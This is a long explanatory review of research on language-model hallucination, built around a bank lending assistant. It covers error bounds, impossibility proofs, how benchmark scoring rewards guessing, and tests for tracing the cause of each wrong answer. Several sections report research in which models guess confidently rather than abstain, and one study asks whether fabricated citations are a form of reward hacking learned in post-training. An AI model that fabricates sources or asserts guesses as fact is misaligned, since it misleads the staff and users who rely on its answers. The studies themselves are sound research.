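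Bank policy has some of this structure. Suppose the only plausible limits on a mortgage were 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% of the value of the house. Each question would have three wrong answers instead of 364. The second term in the theorem would be 2/3, which is larger than a singleton rate of 0.20, so the theorem would guarantee no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions that the model has to answer. If there are four options and the model can't tell them apart, its error rate is at least 75%, as expected from guessing.

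The assumption about the mix of questions fails for the lending assistant. If the bank has never published its policy, the training text contains none of the answers, and the singleton rate of that text is unrelated to how often the assistant will be wrong. A bank that rents its model couldn't calculate the rate anyway, since it can't see the training text. The theorem is still useful to the bank because it explains why a better general-purpose model would not know the bank's limits either.

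Giving up calibration doesn't avoid the problem if the model keeps making new statements of this kind. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's original framework and define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data. They prove that a model with a nonzero innovation rate hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training text alone can't prevent this. Their proof keeps the framework's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't apply where a model can work out the answer.

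### Testing the link on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate by controlling both the facts and how often they appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

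If the models had been calibrated, the bound would give a hallucination rate near 100% at the top of that range. But miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, and the bound subtracts miscalibration, so the lower figure does not contradict the theorem. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied too much between models and datasets to serve as a formula. They treat the bound as a guide to whether the hallucination rate will rise or fall.

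They then fine-tuned (trained further) four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when the rate was lower.

In a further experiment on the role of calibration, Miao and Kearns took a training set with a singleton rate of about 28% and, near the end of training, repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This made the smallest T5 model overconfident about the repeated biographies. Its miscalibration rose, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

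The result supports the trade-off in the theorem but does not yet offer a reliable way to reduce hallucination. In both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repeating examples reduced hallucination only at the start of training, by 8–10%, and increased it late in training. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. All the models were small and learned artificial facts during fine-tuning, so the experiments give good evidence for the mechanism but not for the size of its effect in a commercial model.

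### How marking rewards guessing

Developers can still teach the finished model to admit what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that they have too little reason to do so, because most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability q of being right, a guess earns q points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever q is above zero, even for a birthday, where q may be 1/365.

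Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. These included MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade each response from 1 to 10, but they thought "I don't know" might still score lower under its grading instructions than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Several of the benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and that model may occasionally accept a confident wrong answer as correct.

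Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with OpenAI's published results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the newer model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A bank that chose on accuracy alone would pick the model that gives its staff wrong answers far more often. The newer model isn't reliable either, since 26 of the 48 answers it gave per 100 questions were wrong.

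These figures show that models with similar accuracy can hallucinate at very different rates, but they don't show that benchmarks caused the difference. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Their explanation depends on developers training or selecting models for high benchmark scores, which is plausible in a competitive industry but not established by their theorem.

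Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for more direct evidence that post-training encourages fabrication. He registered his hypotheses in advance and put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to openly available models at different stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. In the first twelve models, asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more after post-training than before it. Adding three more models to the analysis reduced this difference to 41.5 points.

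Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, but it did not. He concludes that rewards may be responsible for the fabrication, but that he has not proved it. A model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply citations when asked, which alone could explain the results. To test whether rewards are the cause, a researcher would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed too.

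### Stating the marking rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing. A wrong answer would lose points, "I don't know" would score zero, and the question would state the penalty. The *Nature* version of their paper calls this an open-rubric evaluation. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above 90%.

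Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some national exams in India and the United States. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will do well when it is heavy, and a model that rarely declines will do well when it is light, so no imperfect model can be best in both cases. If the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust how readily it answers. An auditor can check whether it does by comparing its accuracy and error rates across penalties.

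However, a penalty for wrong answers can, on its own, favor a useless model. If SimpleQA had deducted one point for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. A model that always abstained would have scored higher than both, with zero. The comparison is a little unfair, because the two models were not told about a penalty and might have abstained more if they had been. But it shows why an error score should be reported with a coverage figure.

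The *Nature* version adds experiments on how models respond to such instructions. According to the notes with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the researchers put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models under different instructions about when to abstain. They graded the answers with SimpleQA's grading prompt and used resampling to check whether differences between conditions could be due to chance.

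This design holds each model fixed and varies only the instructions. It can show whether an existing model abstains more when the instructions give it a reason to, which matters to a bank that can write its own instructions but can't retrain the model. The design doesn't test whether years of right-or-wrong marking caused models to guess, or whether training against open rubrics would make them hallucinate less.

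## Whether any system can avoid hallucination altogether

A system can avoid hallucination altogether if it is free to say "I don't know", and even a very simple system can do this while still answering some questions. Several papers nonetheless claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. Critics of the best-known proof accept its mathematics but question whether its assumptions match the conditions in which people use language models.

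### Building a truth that contradicts every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that returns a string of text for any string it is given. A function f gives the one correct output for every input, and the model is trained on examples of f. Each new example may produce a new version of the model. They define a model as hallucinating with respect to f if every version of it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

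The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It works as follows:

1. List every version of every model. This is possible because all current language models finish within a time limit that grows moderately with the length of the input, and a computer can list all programs of that kind.
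2. List every possible input, and imagine running each version on each input.
3. Define the true answer to input 0 as something other than the output of version 0, the true answer to input 1 as something other than the output of version 1, and so on.

The table below shows the idea with invented numbers. Each true answer is one more than the bold entry above it.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
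|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | **80** | 86 | 91 |
| Version 1 | 81 | **85** | 70 |
| Version 2 | 60 | 86 | **90** |
| True answer | 81 | 86 | 91 |

Version 0 is right about inputs 1 and 2 but wrong about input 0. If the table continues forever, every version is wrong about at least one input. A program can still compute the true answers. For input 5, for example, it can run version 5 on that input and add one to the result.

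A single error per version would hardly matter, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the construction. They make the true answer to each input differ from the output of every version with the same or a lower number. For example, the true answer to input 5 differs from the outputs of versions 0 to 5. Version 5 is therefore wrong about input 5 and every input after it.

If running time is unlimited, no computer can list all the programs that always return an answer. For models in general, Xu and colleagues therefore apply the argument to one model at a time, using a separate f for each. They add that a model cannot avoid hallucination by checking its own work. The proof still applies because a model that reviews its answers is itself a program, as is a group of models that vote.

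### Errors in some possible world

The proof shows that for every language model there is a possible set of correct answers that the model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of it. This is the weakest step, since the proof constructs the correct answers to contradict the model's outputs and gives no reason to think that the correct answers about birthdays or loan limits follow that pattern.

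They do name some real tasks that language models cannot always do. One is to write out every string of n characters from a two-character alphabet. There are 2ⁿ of them, more than a billion when n is 30, so no model with a moderate time limit can finish for large n. Another is to decide whether one statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language, follows from another, which no program can do correctly in every case.

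Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that the proof counts it as an error when a model replies that it cannot do the task. He also points out that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length. There are therefore only finitely many, and a model with enough data and resources could in theory learn them all.

The proof also does not give an error rate or identify which everyday questions a model will get wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for hallucinations on problems a model has the computing power to solve. Finding a loan limit in a policy document is such a problem, so the proof cannot explain why the lending assistant would get it wrong. They also accept that their theorem about models in general does not apply to a system that gets information about the truth from a source other than training examples,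 such as a database.

Later versions of the argument relax some of these conditions. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends it to models that output probabilities and to questions with several correct answers, by counting every answer as correct except the model's most probable output. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the proof and acknowledges its assumption that the truth is defined outside the list of models. Both papers still define the truth so that it contradicts the models.

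### How infinitely many errors can be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and prove a stronger version: there is a single set of correct answers that no computable language model can fully match. They then argue that this result has no practical importance, because a system can have infinitely many inputs that it gets wrong and still almost never make an error in use.

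Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A system that answers only the first 20 questions correctly gets infinitely many questions wrong, but only about one in a million of the answers it gives is wrong. At 1,000 questions a day, the lending assistant would make such an error about once every 1,000 days.

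Suzuki and colleagues prove that one training method can bring the probability of a false answer arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the correct answers are. The method is pure memorisation. The program stores the questions and answers from its training data, returns the stored answer if a question is repeated, and otherwise returns a blank. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough examples the program will have stored nearly everything people ask.

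The theorem assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that training questions arise in the same way as users' questions. It can also require an enormous amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁷¹ possible strings of 50 characters, and the number of examples that guarantees success also grows exponentially with length. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method could do much better in the worst case without assuming something about the structure of language.

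They do not recommend memorisation as a practical method. They conclude that if hallucination causes trouble in practice, the fault lies in the data or the algorithm, not in the diagonal argument. The theorem supports that conclusion, but it does not show that any developer could gather enough data to make hallucination negligible. The theorem is also consistent with the singleton-rate bound, which concerns the errors that remain after training on a given amount of text.

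### Avoiding invalid output by covering less

Other proofs concern producing new text without a question to answer. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an opponent secretly picks a set of valid strings from a possibly infinite list of candidate sets. The opponent reveals the valid strings one at a time, and after each one a program must output a valid string that the opponent has not yet revealed. The program gets no feedback on whether it succeeded.

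They show that for every such list, a program exists that makes only finitely many errors and then produces only valid strings. But the program cannot detect when it has reached that point, and it may succeed only by drawing on an ever smaller part of the valid set.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, and the valid set is either all whole numbers or all those from some unknown starting point upwards. So far the lowest number revealed is −5 and the highest is 20. The program can safely output 21, 22 and 23, because every candidate set that fits the examples contains them. But only some of those sets contain −6. A program that never goes below the lowest number it has seen will make no errors, but if the valid set is all whole numbers, it will always leave out infinitely many of them.

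Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that better programming cannot remove this trade-off. They say a program has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string it has not been shown. For most lists of interest, no program that writes one token at a time can achieve breadth without also producing invalid strings. These are the lists for which no program can reliably identify the true candidate from valid examples alone. The result covers today's language models, including those that use tools such as a code interpreter, and later work extended it to other kinds of program.

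The impossibility depends on the program seeing only valid examples. If it also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid, it can achieve breadth without errors for every list. In the number example, learning that −6 is invalid would settle the question. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training, because human feedback can supply such examples.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites a proof that, for every list, a program that accepts partial breadth can eventually stop making errors and still produce half of the valid strings. No program can guarantee more than half, because the opponent may reveal the other half first.

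Panigrahi and colleagues also study programs that never stop making errors, and measure the share of their outputs that are wrong in the long run. For any rate above zero, such as 30%, they construct a collection of candidate sets on which some program can achieve that error rate but no program can achieve a lower one. These collections are too large to write as a list, even an infinite one. The researchers therefore establish a minimum hallucination rate, but only for artificial collections they designed for the proof.

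The trade-off matters most for open-ended writing, where users want variety. The lending assistant only needs to give one correct answer to each question, not to be capable of producing every true sentence about lending.

### Questions that go beyond past experience

Bowen Xu rejects the diagonal proof but reaches a similar conclusion. He separates two types of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts a fact that was in its training data. Developers can in principle correct this. In false generalisation, a model wrongly extends what it has learned to a new case. He argues that false generalisation is inevitable in an open world, where tasks are unlimited and the future need not resemble the past. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered.

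He argues that a second model added to detect errors would have the same problem, because it must also judge cases unlike those it learned from. He also doesn't accept abstention as a full solution. A system that has been told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. If it said "I don't know" to everything outside its records, it would be little more than a database.

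This argument concerns what people should want from an intelligent system and contains no new theorem. It shows that past data cannot guarantee correct answers to new questions, but not that a particular system will give false ones, since a generalisation without a guarantee may still be right. The conclusion also depends on how open the world is. A bank's written policy is a limited set of documents, although staff can ask about it in unlimited ways and the bank can change it. If the assistant quoted last month's limit, Bowen Xu would call that outdated knowledge rather than hallucination, but the loan officer would be misled either way.

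### An impossibility theorem about confidence

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks inside the model. He pictures the production of an answer as an auction in which components of the model, such as the attention heads that select relevant parts of the text, use their partial knowledge to bid for influence. He would like the process to meet four conditions:

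- Each component reports its knowledge truthfully.
- The components' contributions balance to zero, so that combining them creates no extra information.
- Every component with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

His main theorem shows that no process can meet all four when the components all hold a fact and compete to assert it. The proof adapts a result from the economics of auctions, where a scheme that makes honesty each participant's best strategy and picks the best outcome generally cannot also make the payments balance. The proof assumes that the components' knowledge is statistically independent, which Karpowicz says is usually too strong for real neural networks. He therefore adds two versions of the theorem, one for components that report probabilities and one for a simplified transformer, the design behind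 most current language models.

Despite the paper's title, none of these versions proves that a model must state falsehoods. Karpowicz defines hallucination as confidence beyond what the components' knowledge supports, and he says that an overconfident answer may still be true. In the transformer version, the amount of excess confidence also depends on how the analyst divides the model into components, so a different division changes the amount even though the model's output stays the same.

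In Karpowicz's own example, a user asks how trade talks between two countries ended, and the model knows that the talks took place but not their outcome. The model could answer honestly, without hallucinating, by saying that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it does not know the result. Karpowicz notes that this answer would leave the user less satisfied, a drawback many banks would accept.

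### What a system gives up by declining

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that every language model must hallucinate. Their system answers questions using a fixed question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. As long as the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. It closely resembles the memorising program of Suzuki and colleagues, but outputs "I don't know" where that program outputs a blank.

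Xu and colleagues count declining to answer as an error, so by their definition this system hallucinates on nearly every input. They exempt models that never answer, but maintain that any model that answers some questions from outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". That claim is weak, because the calculator answers sums that nobody has stored, and its answer to 3 + 8 is wrong only in a world where 3 + 8 is not 11.

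The more serious objection is that such a system would be of little use. If the bank stored approved answers to common policy questions and required an exact match, staff who worded a question differently would get no answer. If the bank used a language model to match their wording to the stored questions, the system would answer more of them, but the model could pick the wrong question and the bank would lose the guarantee.

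Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. The system may reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to yes-or-no questions, and only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a hallucination.

A standard set of axioms for arithmetic proves some statements about whole numbers, disproves others, and leaves the rest unsettled. An ideal system would say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, and it could abstain on the rest. Imamura shows that no program that always finishes can do this.

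A program could search for a proof and a disproof of a statement at the same time and answer when it found either. It would eventually settle every statement that the axioms settle, but it would search forever on the others. To abstain on those, it has to stop searching, and any rule for stopping will make it give up too early on some statements that do have a proof or disproof.

If the ideal system existed, a computer could check whether any given statement was one that the system answered "yes" to. The set of those statements would include every provable statement and exclude every disprovable one. Logicians have long known that no such set exists, and they call the provable and disprovable statements computably inseparable. Imamura presents his result as an application of this classical theorem and claims no new mathematics.

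A system that is never wrong must therefore abstain on infinitely many questions that have a provable answer. If it abstained on only finitely many, a programmer could add those answers by hand and obtain the ideal system. As with the diagonal argument, these cases could be infinite in number and still rare, and Imamura does not estimate how much coverage a system loses in practice.

The obstacle also disappears in simpler subjects. A program can correctly answer every question about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication, although Xu and colleagues point out that the time required grows extremely fast. Checking whether a loan is within a stated limit is far simpler. If the lending assistant has to decline many questions, it is more likely because its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well.

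### What has been proved, and for which systems

| Kind of system | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|
| Any language model that a computer can run, if it must give the correct output for every input | For each model, some possible truth makes it wrong on infinitely many inputs (Xu and colleagues) |
| A system trained on enough correct examples of the questions that users ask | The probability of a false answer can be as low as anyone chooses, but the data needed may be impossibly large (Suzuki and colleagues) |
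| A program that learns only from valid examples and writes one token at a time | It can eventually stop producing invalid text (Kleinberg and Mullainathan), but usually not while remaining able to produce all valid text (Kalavasis and colleagues) |
| A model whose components contest a fact that they all hold | It cannot meet four ideal conditions at once, though its answer may be true (Karpowicz) |
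| A system that may decline to answer | It can avoid every false answer (Kalai and colleagues), but in subjects such as arithmetic it cannot also answer every question that has a proof (Imamura) |

None of these results proves that a system that may decline to answer must sometimes give false answers to the questions people actually ask, or that it could answer most of those questions without ever being wrong. They also don't establish how many errors the lending assistant will still make or how many of those the bank could remove, so the bank has to find out by examining the assistant's mistakes.

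## Sorting a system's errors into reducible and irreducible

An error is irreducible only relative to a stated set of remedies, so a validator has to find the cause of each of the lending assistant's errors before deciding what can be done about it. For example, more training on public text won't correct an error about an unpublished loan limit, but pasting the policy into the prompt probably will.

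### Irreducible by what means

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) discusses this problem in models that engineers use to judge risk and reliability. It calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (its word for aleatoric) if the modeller does not. Two competent people can therefore label the same uncertainty differently because they have different options for reducing it. A vendor that can't see a bank's policy might call an error about that policy aleatory, while the bank would call it epistemic.

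Hüllermeier and Waegeman also find the word "reducible" vague. Uncertainty is usually called reducible if more examples would reduce it while the rest of the problem stays fixed. In their counterexample, two groups of points overlap when the learner has only one measurement of each point. More examples would not show which group a point in the overlap belongs to, but a second measurement separates the groups and removes the uncertainty.

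Even for the same prediction problem, researchers' definitions of epistemic (reducible) and aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has narrowed its theories to two: an event is certain, or it is impossible. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining theories disagree would put it at its maximum, while those who count the remaining theories would put it near zero. Researchers also disagree about the error left over when a straight line is fitted to curved data. Some call it aleatoric because no amount of data would improve the line, while others call it epistemic because a curve would fit better.

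Formulas meant to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty do poorly in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across many methods, so the second estimate added little information to the first.

The uncertainty in an ambiguous prompt is irreducible only if the model has to answer at once. As Kirchhof and colleagues point out, a system that can ask the user what they meant can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) nonetheless classes this uncertainty as aleatoric, on the grounds that even a "perfect model" could not resolve it. Uncertainty that seems reducible can also turn out to be irreducible, when a system looks up a missing fact and the sources leave the question open.

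Several researchers conclude that two categories are too few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that people use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division "too crude" for language models, though possibly still useful as a conceptual foundation. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* questions the division for all of machine learning.

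These criticisms undermine the idea that every answer has a fixed irreducible part that a formula can extract, but they don't rule out calling an error irreducible under stated conditions. For example, a validator can test the claim that an error is irreducible when the assistant has the current policy but can't ask the officer anything.

### Three views of what remains

Pesaranghader and Li treat hallucination as a "persistent limitation" of the technology that its users have to manage. They propose a repeating cycle of detecting an error, tracing it to the model, the data or the context, applying a remedy that suits the cause, and testing again. If an error comes from outdated data, for example, they recommend fetching current documents rather than retraining the model. This approach suits banks, which already assume that some model risk will remain.

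However, a bank that regards hallucination as inherent may tolerate wrong answers it could have prevented. The two OpenAI models compared earlier on SimpleQA were about equally accurate, but one gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it rarely declined to answer. A difference that large can't be a fixed property of the technology. Pesaranghader and Li's search for causes partly guards against tolerating preventable errors, but only if the bank also asks why the system answered instead of declining.

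Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing supports a second view, that hallucination is an avoidable assertion made under uncertainty. A model that has never encountered someone's birthday can avoid a false assertion by answering "I don't know", even though its uncertainty may be permanent.

A model can decline at the right moments only if it has a signal that separates wrong answers from right ones, and Yona and colleagues doubt that models have a good enough one. In the simulation described earlier, reaching a 5% error rate meant withholding about half of the right answers. They estimate that the loss would still be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the published range, and would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. They also cite an experiment in which training models to confess to intentional safety violations did not carry over to hallucinations. "Choice" is therefore misleading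 if it suggests that the model can tell which of its answers are false.

Yona and colleagues propose the third view, that only confident errors are hallucinations. Suppose a well-calibrated system has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. To avoid giving the 40 wrong answers, it would have to withhold all 100, including the 60 right ones. If it gives them all with a suitable warning, the user gets the 60 right answers, and none of the 40 errors counts as a hallucination under this definition. The warning should reflect how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if someone asks again. Yona and colleagues think developers can match warnings to this likelihood more easily than they can make a model perfectly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, because the match depends only on the model's behaviour, not on whether its answers are true.

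But a model that gives the same wrong loan limit every time would state it confidently and still meet their standard. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge will remove them. A warning may also be of little use in lending, because an officer who reads "probably 80%" can't approve a loan on that basis and has to look up the policy, just as if the assistant had declined to answer.

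The bank can sort each error without choosing between these views, by asking whether the assistant could have answered correctly and, if not, whether it could have declined to answer or warned the officer.

### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

A validator who knows the right answer can narrow down the cause with three cheap tests.

1. **Repeat the question unchanged, perhaps ten times.** If the assistant is right nine times, the original error was probably sampling variation. If the answers scatter and the right one is no more common than the others, the assistant is probably guessing. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, it may have learned something false or outdated, or may be making the same mistake in reasoning. Pesaranghader and Li warn that measures based on a model's uncertainty "fail completely" on consistent errors of this kind.
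2. **Reword the question.** Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that puts a company's second-quarter profit at $3.7 billion in reply to one wording and $4.1 billion in reply to another. They treat such contradictions as a sign of unstable or weak reasoning. If the answer becomes right only when the new wording adds a missing detail, the original question was ambiguous.
3. **Supply the relevant document.** If this corrects the answer, the assistant lacked the fact or had learned a wrong version of it. If the error survives, the cause is more likely to be the reasoning or the question, or the document may not contain the answer.

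The third test does not show whether the fact was absent from training, has since changed, or was false in the training text. To find out, the validator can compare the wrong answer with older policies and public web pages. A bank that only wants to correct the answer can skip this comparison, because the remedy in all three cases is to give the model the current document.

When an assistant guesses because marking encouraged it to, the error usually has a second cause, which is that the assistant lacked the fact it needed. The validator can test for the guessing habit by repeating the question with an instruction that a wrong answer will be penalised more than "I don't know".

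| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact absent from training | Repeated answers scatter; the document corrects them | Supply the document |
| Fact since changed | The same answer each time, matching an older policy | Supply the current version |
| Ambiguous question | Adding a missing detail corrects the answer | Have the assistant ask what the user means |
| Sampling variation | Most repeated answers are right | Use the most common of several answers, or reduce the randomness |
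| Weak reasoning | The error survives the document, or the answer changes with the wording | Have the model write out its steps, or use a calculator or a better model |
| False training data | The same answer each time, matching a published error | Supply the document |
| Guess encouraged by marking | No available source has the answer; the assistant declines once told of a penalty | Change the instructions, or set a confidence threshold for answering |

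Choosing the most common of many sampled answers corrects sampling variation only if the assistant gives the right answer more often than any other. If it gives the right limit 40% of the time and one particular wrong limit 50% of the time, this method will select the wrong limit nearly every time.

### Ten errors by the lending assistant

Suppose the assistant relies only on what it learned in training, and a validator collects ten of its wrong answers. All the questions, answers and test results in this table are invented.

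| | Question | Wrong answer (right answer) | Test results | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the loan limit on a holiday home? | 85% (75%) | Repeats range from 75% to 90%; the policy corrects it | Fact absent from training |
| 2 | How long must a self-employed applicant have been trading? | One year (two) | Repeats range from six months to three years; the policy corrects it | Fact absent from training |
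| 3 | What is the longest car loan? | 60 months (72) | Always 60, the limit in an old brochure; the policy corrects it | Fact since changed |
| 4 | What is the limit? | 80%, for mortgages (90%, for car loans) | Right once the officer names the product | Ambiguous question |
| 5 | How long is the offer valid? | 90 days, for a mortgage offer (30, for a rate quote) | Right once the officer says which offer | Ambiguous question |
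| 6 | Does a driving licence prove identity? | No (yes) | Right in nine of ten repeats, with or without the policy | Sampling variation |
| 7 | How much more can we lend on a $400,000 house with $50,000 owing, if the limit is 80%? | $320,000 ($270,000) | Usually ignores the existing debt, even with the policy | Weak reasoning |
| 8 | What is the limit for a first-time buyer of a new flat? | 90% (80%) | Quotes the general rule from the policy and misses the exception for new flats | Weak reasoning |
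| 9 | Is there a fee for early repayment? | Yes, 2% (no) | Always 2%, as in a mistaken web article; the policy corrects it | False training data |
| 10 | Will the mortgage limit rise next year? | Yes, to 85% (not yet decided) | No document has the answer; declines once told of a penalty | Guess encouraged by marking |

If the bank can only supply the current policy, it can correct errors 1, 2, 3 and 9, and the other six of the ten are irreducible. If the assistant can also ask the officer a question, it can correct errors 4 and 5, which leaves four irreducible. Taking the most common of several answers corrects error 6, and better reasoning could correct errors 7 and 8, which would leave only error 10. The number of irreducible errors therefore depends on which remedies are available.

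Error 10 remains because the credit committee hasn't set next year's limit, so nobody can supply it. The assistant can still avoid the false answer by saying that the limit is undecided.

This count assumes that every remedy always works, but the assistant may still misread the policy or fail to notice that a question is ambiguous. Ten errors also show only which causes exist, not how common each one is.

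### Right once, but not every time

Error 6 is easy to miss in testing. If the assistant answers a question correctly nine times in ten, a validator who asks it once has a 90% chance of seeing no error, and one who asks it ten times still has about a 35% chance.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind tested this kind of inconsistency on a larger scale by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The questions came in 136 families of four closely related versions. A model passed a family only if all 16 of its answers, four per version, were right, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

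The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on 92.4% of the families, and the weakest on 18.6%. But almost every model got almost every family right at least once. Kelly and colleagues report that 12 representative models from three developers did so on 98.5% to 100% of families, and Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, gives 99.3% to 100% for the 12 top-scoring models. Most failures therefore came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

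Sampling variation is only part of that inconsistency. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered all 16 versions correctly in about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families. A model can fail a family because one version is harder for it or because its answers to the same version vary, so a tester has to keep the wording fixed to isolate sampling variation.

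The figures also don't predict how often the lending assistant would fail. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam leaves out questions that those models always answered correctly. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, but the assistant works with text. Extra reasoning also helped much more on text and symbols than on images. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models.

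### Errors that the model's uncertainty does not show

Repeating a question exposes an error only if the answers vary. In July 2026, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argued that one part of a language model's error is invisible from inside the model. He compares the model with a stronger one, which he calls the oracle. For each token that the model might write next, let d be the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the oracle's. Averaging over the tokens that the model might write gives

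average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which reflects how far the model differs from the oracle on average. The second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly the difference is spread across the possible tokens. "Error" here means disagreement with the oracle, a stronger model that may itself be wrong.

For example, suppose the model gives "80%" and "85%" a probability of 0.5 each, while the oracle gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Then d is −0.47 for "80%" and 0.92 for "85%". The squared bias is 0.05 and the variance is 0.48. If the oracle had also given each answer 0.5, both terms would be zero for the same model, so the variance cannot be calculated from the model's probabilities alone.

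They cannot reveal the bias either, since that also fell to zero in the example. Chakrabarti distinguishes the two terms because the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, appears in the formula for bias but not in the one for variance. But expanding the variance formula also gives a part that depends only on the model's probabilities. The algebra shows that measuring either term requires an outside reference, but the claim that variance is the better hidden of the two depends on his experiments alone.

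Chakrabarti studied long factual answers by openly available models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. When a model began a false claim, its entropy rose but halved within one token, while its disagreement with the oracle took three to five tokens to halve. The model then continued from text that included the false claim, and its next claim was more likely to be false too, an effect called snowballing. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it was 1.71 times as likely.

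He also tested semantic entropy, a score based on how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. In four Qwen3 models, the score was 28–34% lower on false claims that followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The warning signal weakened but did not disappear, so "invisible" overstates what he measured.

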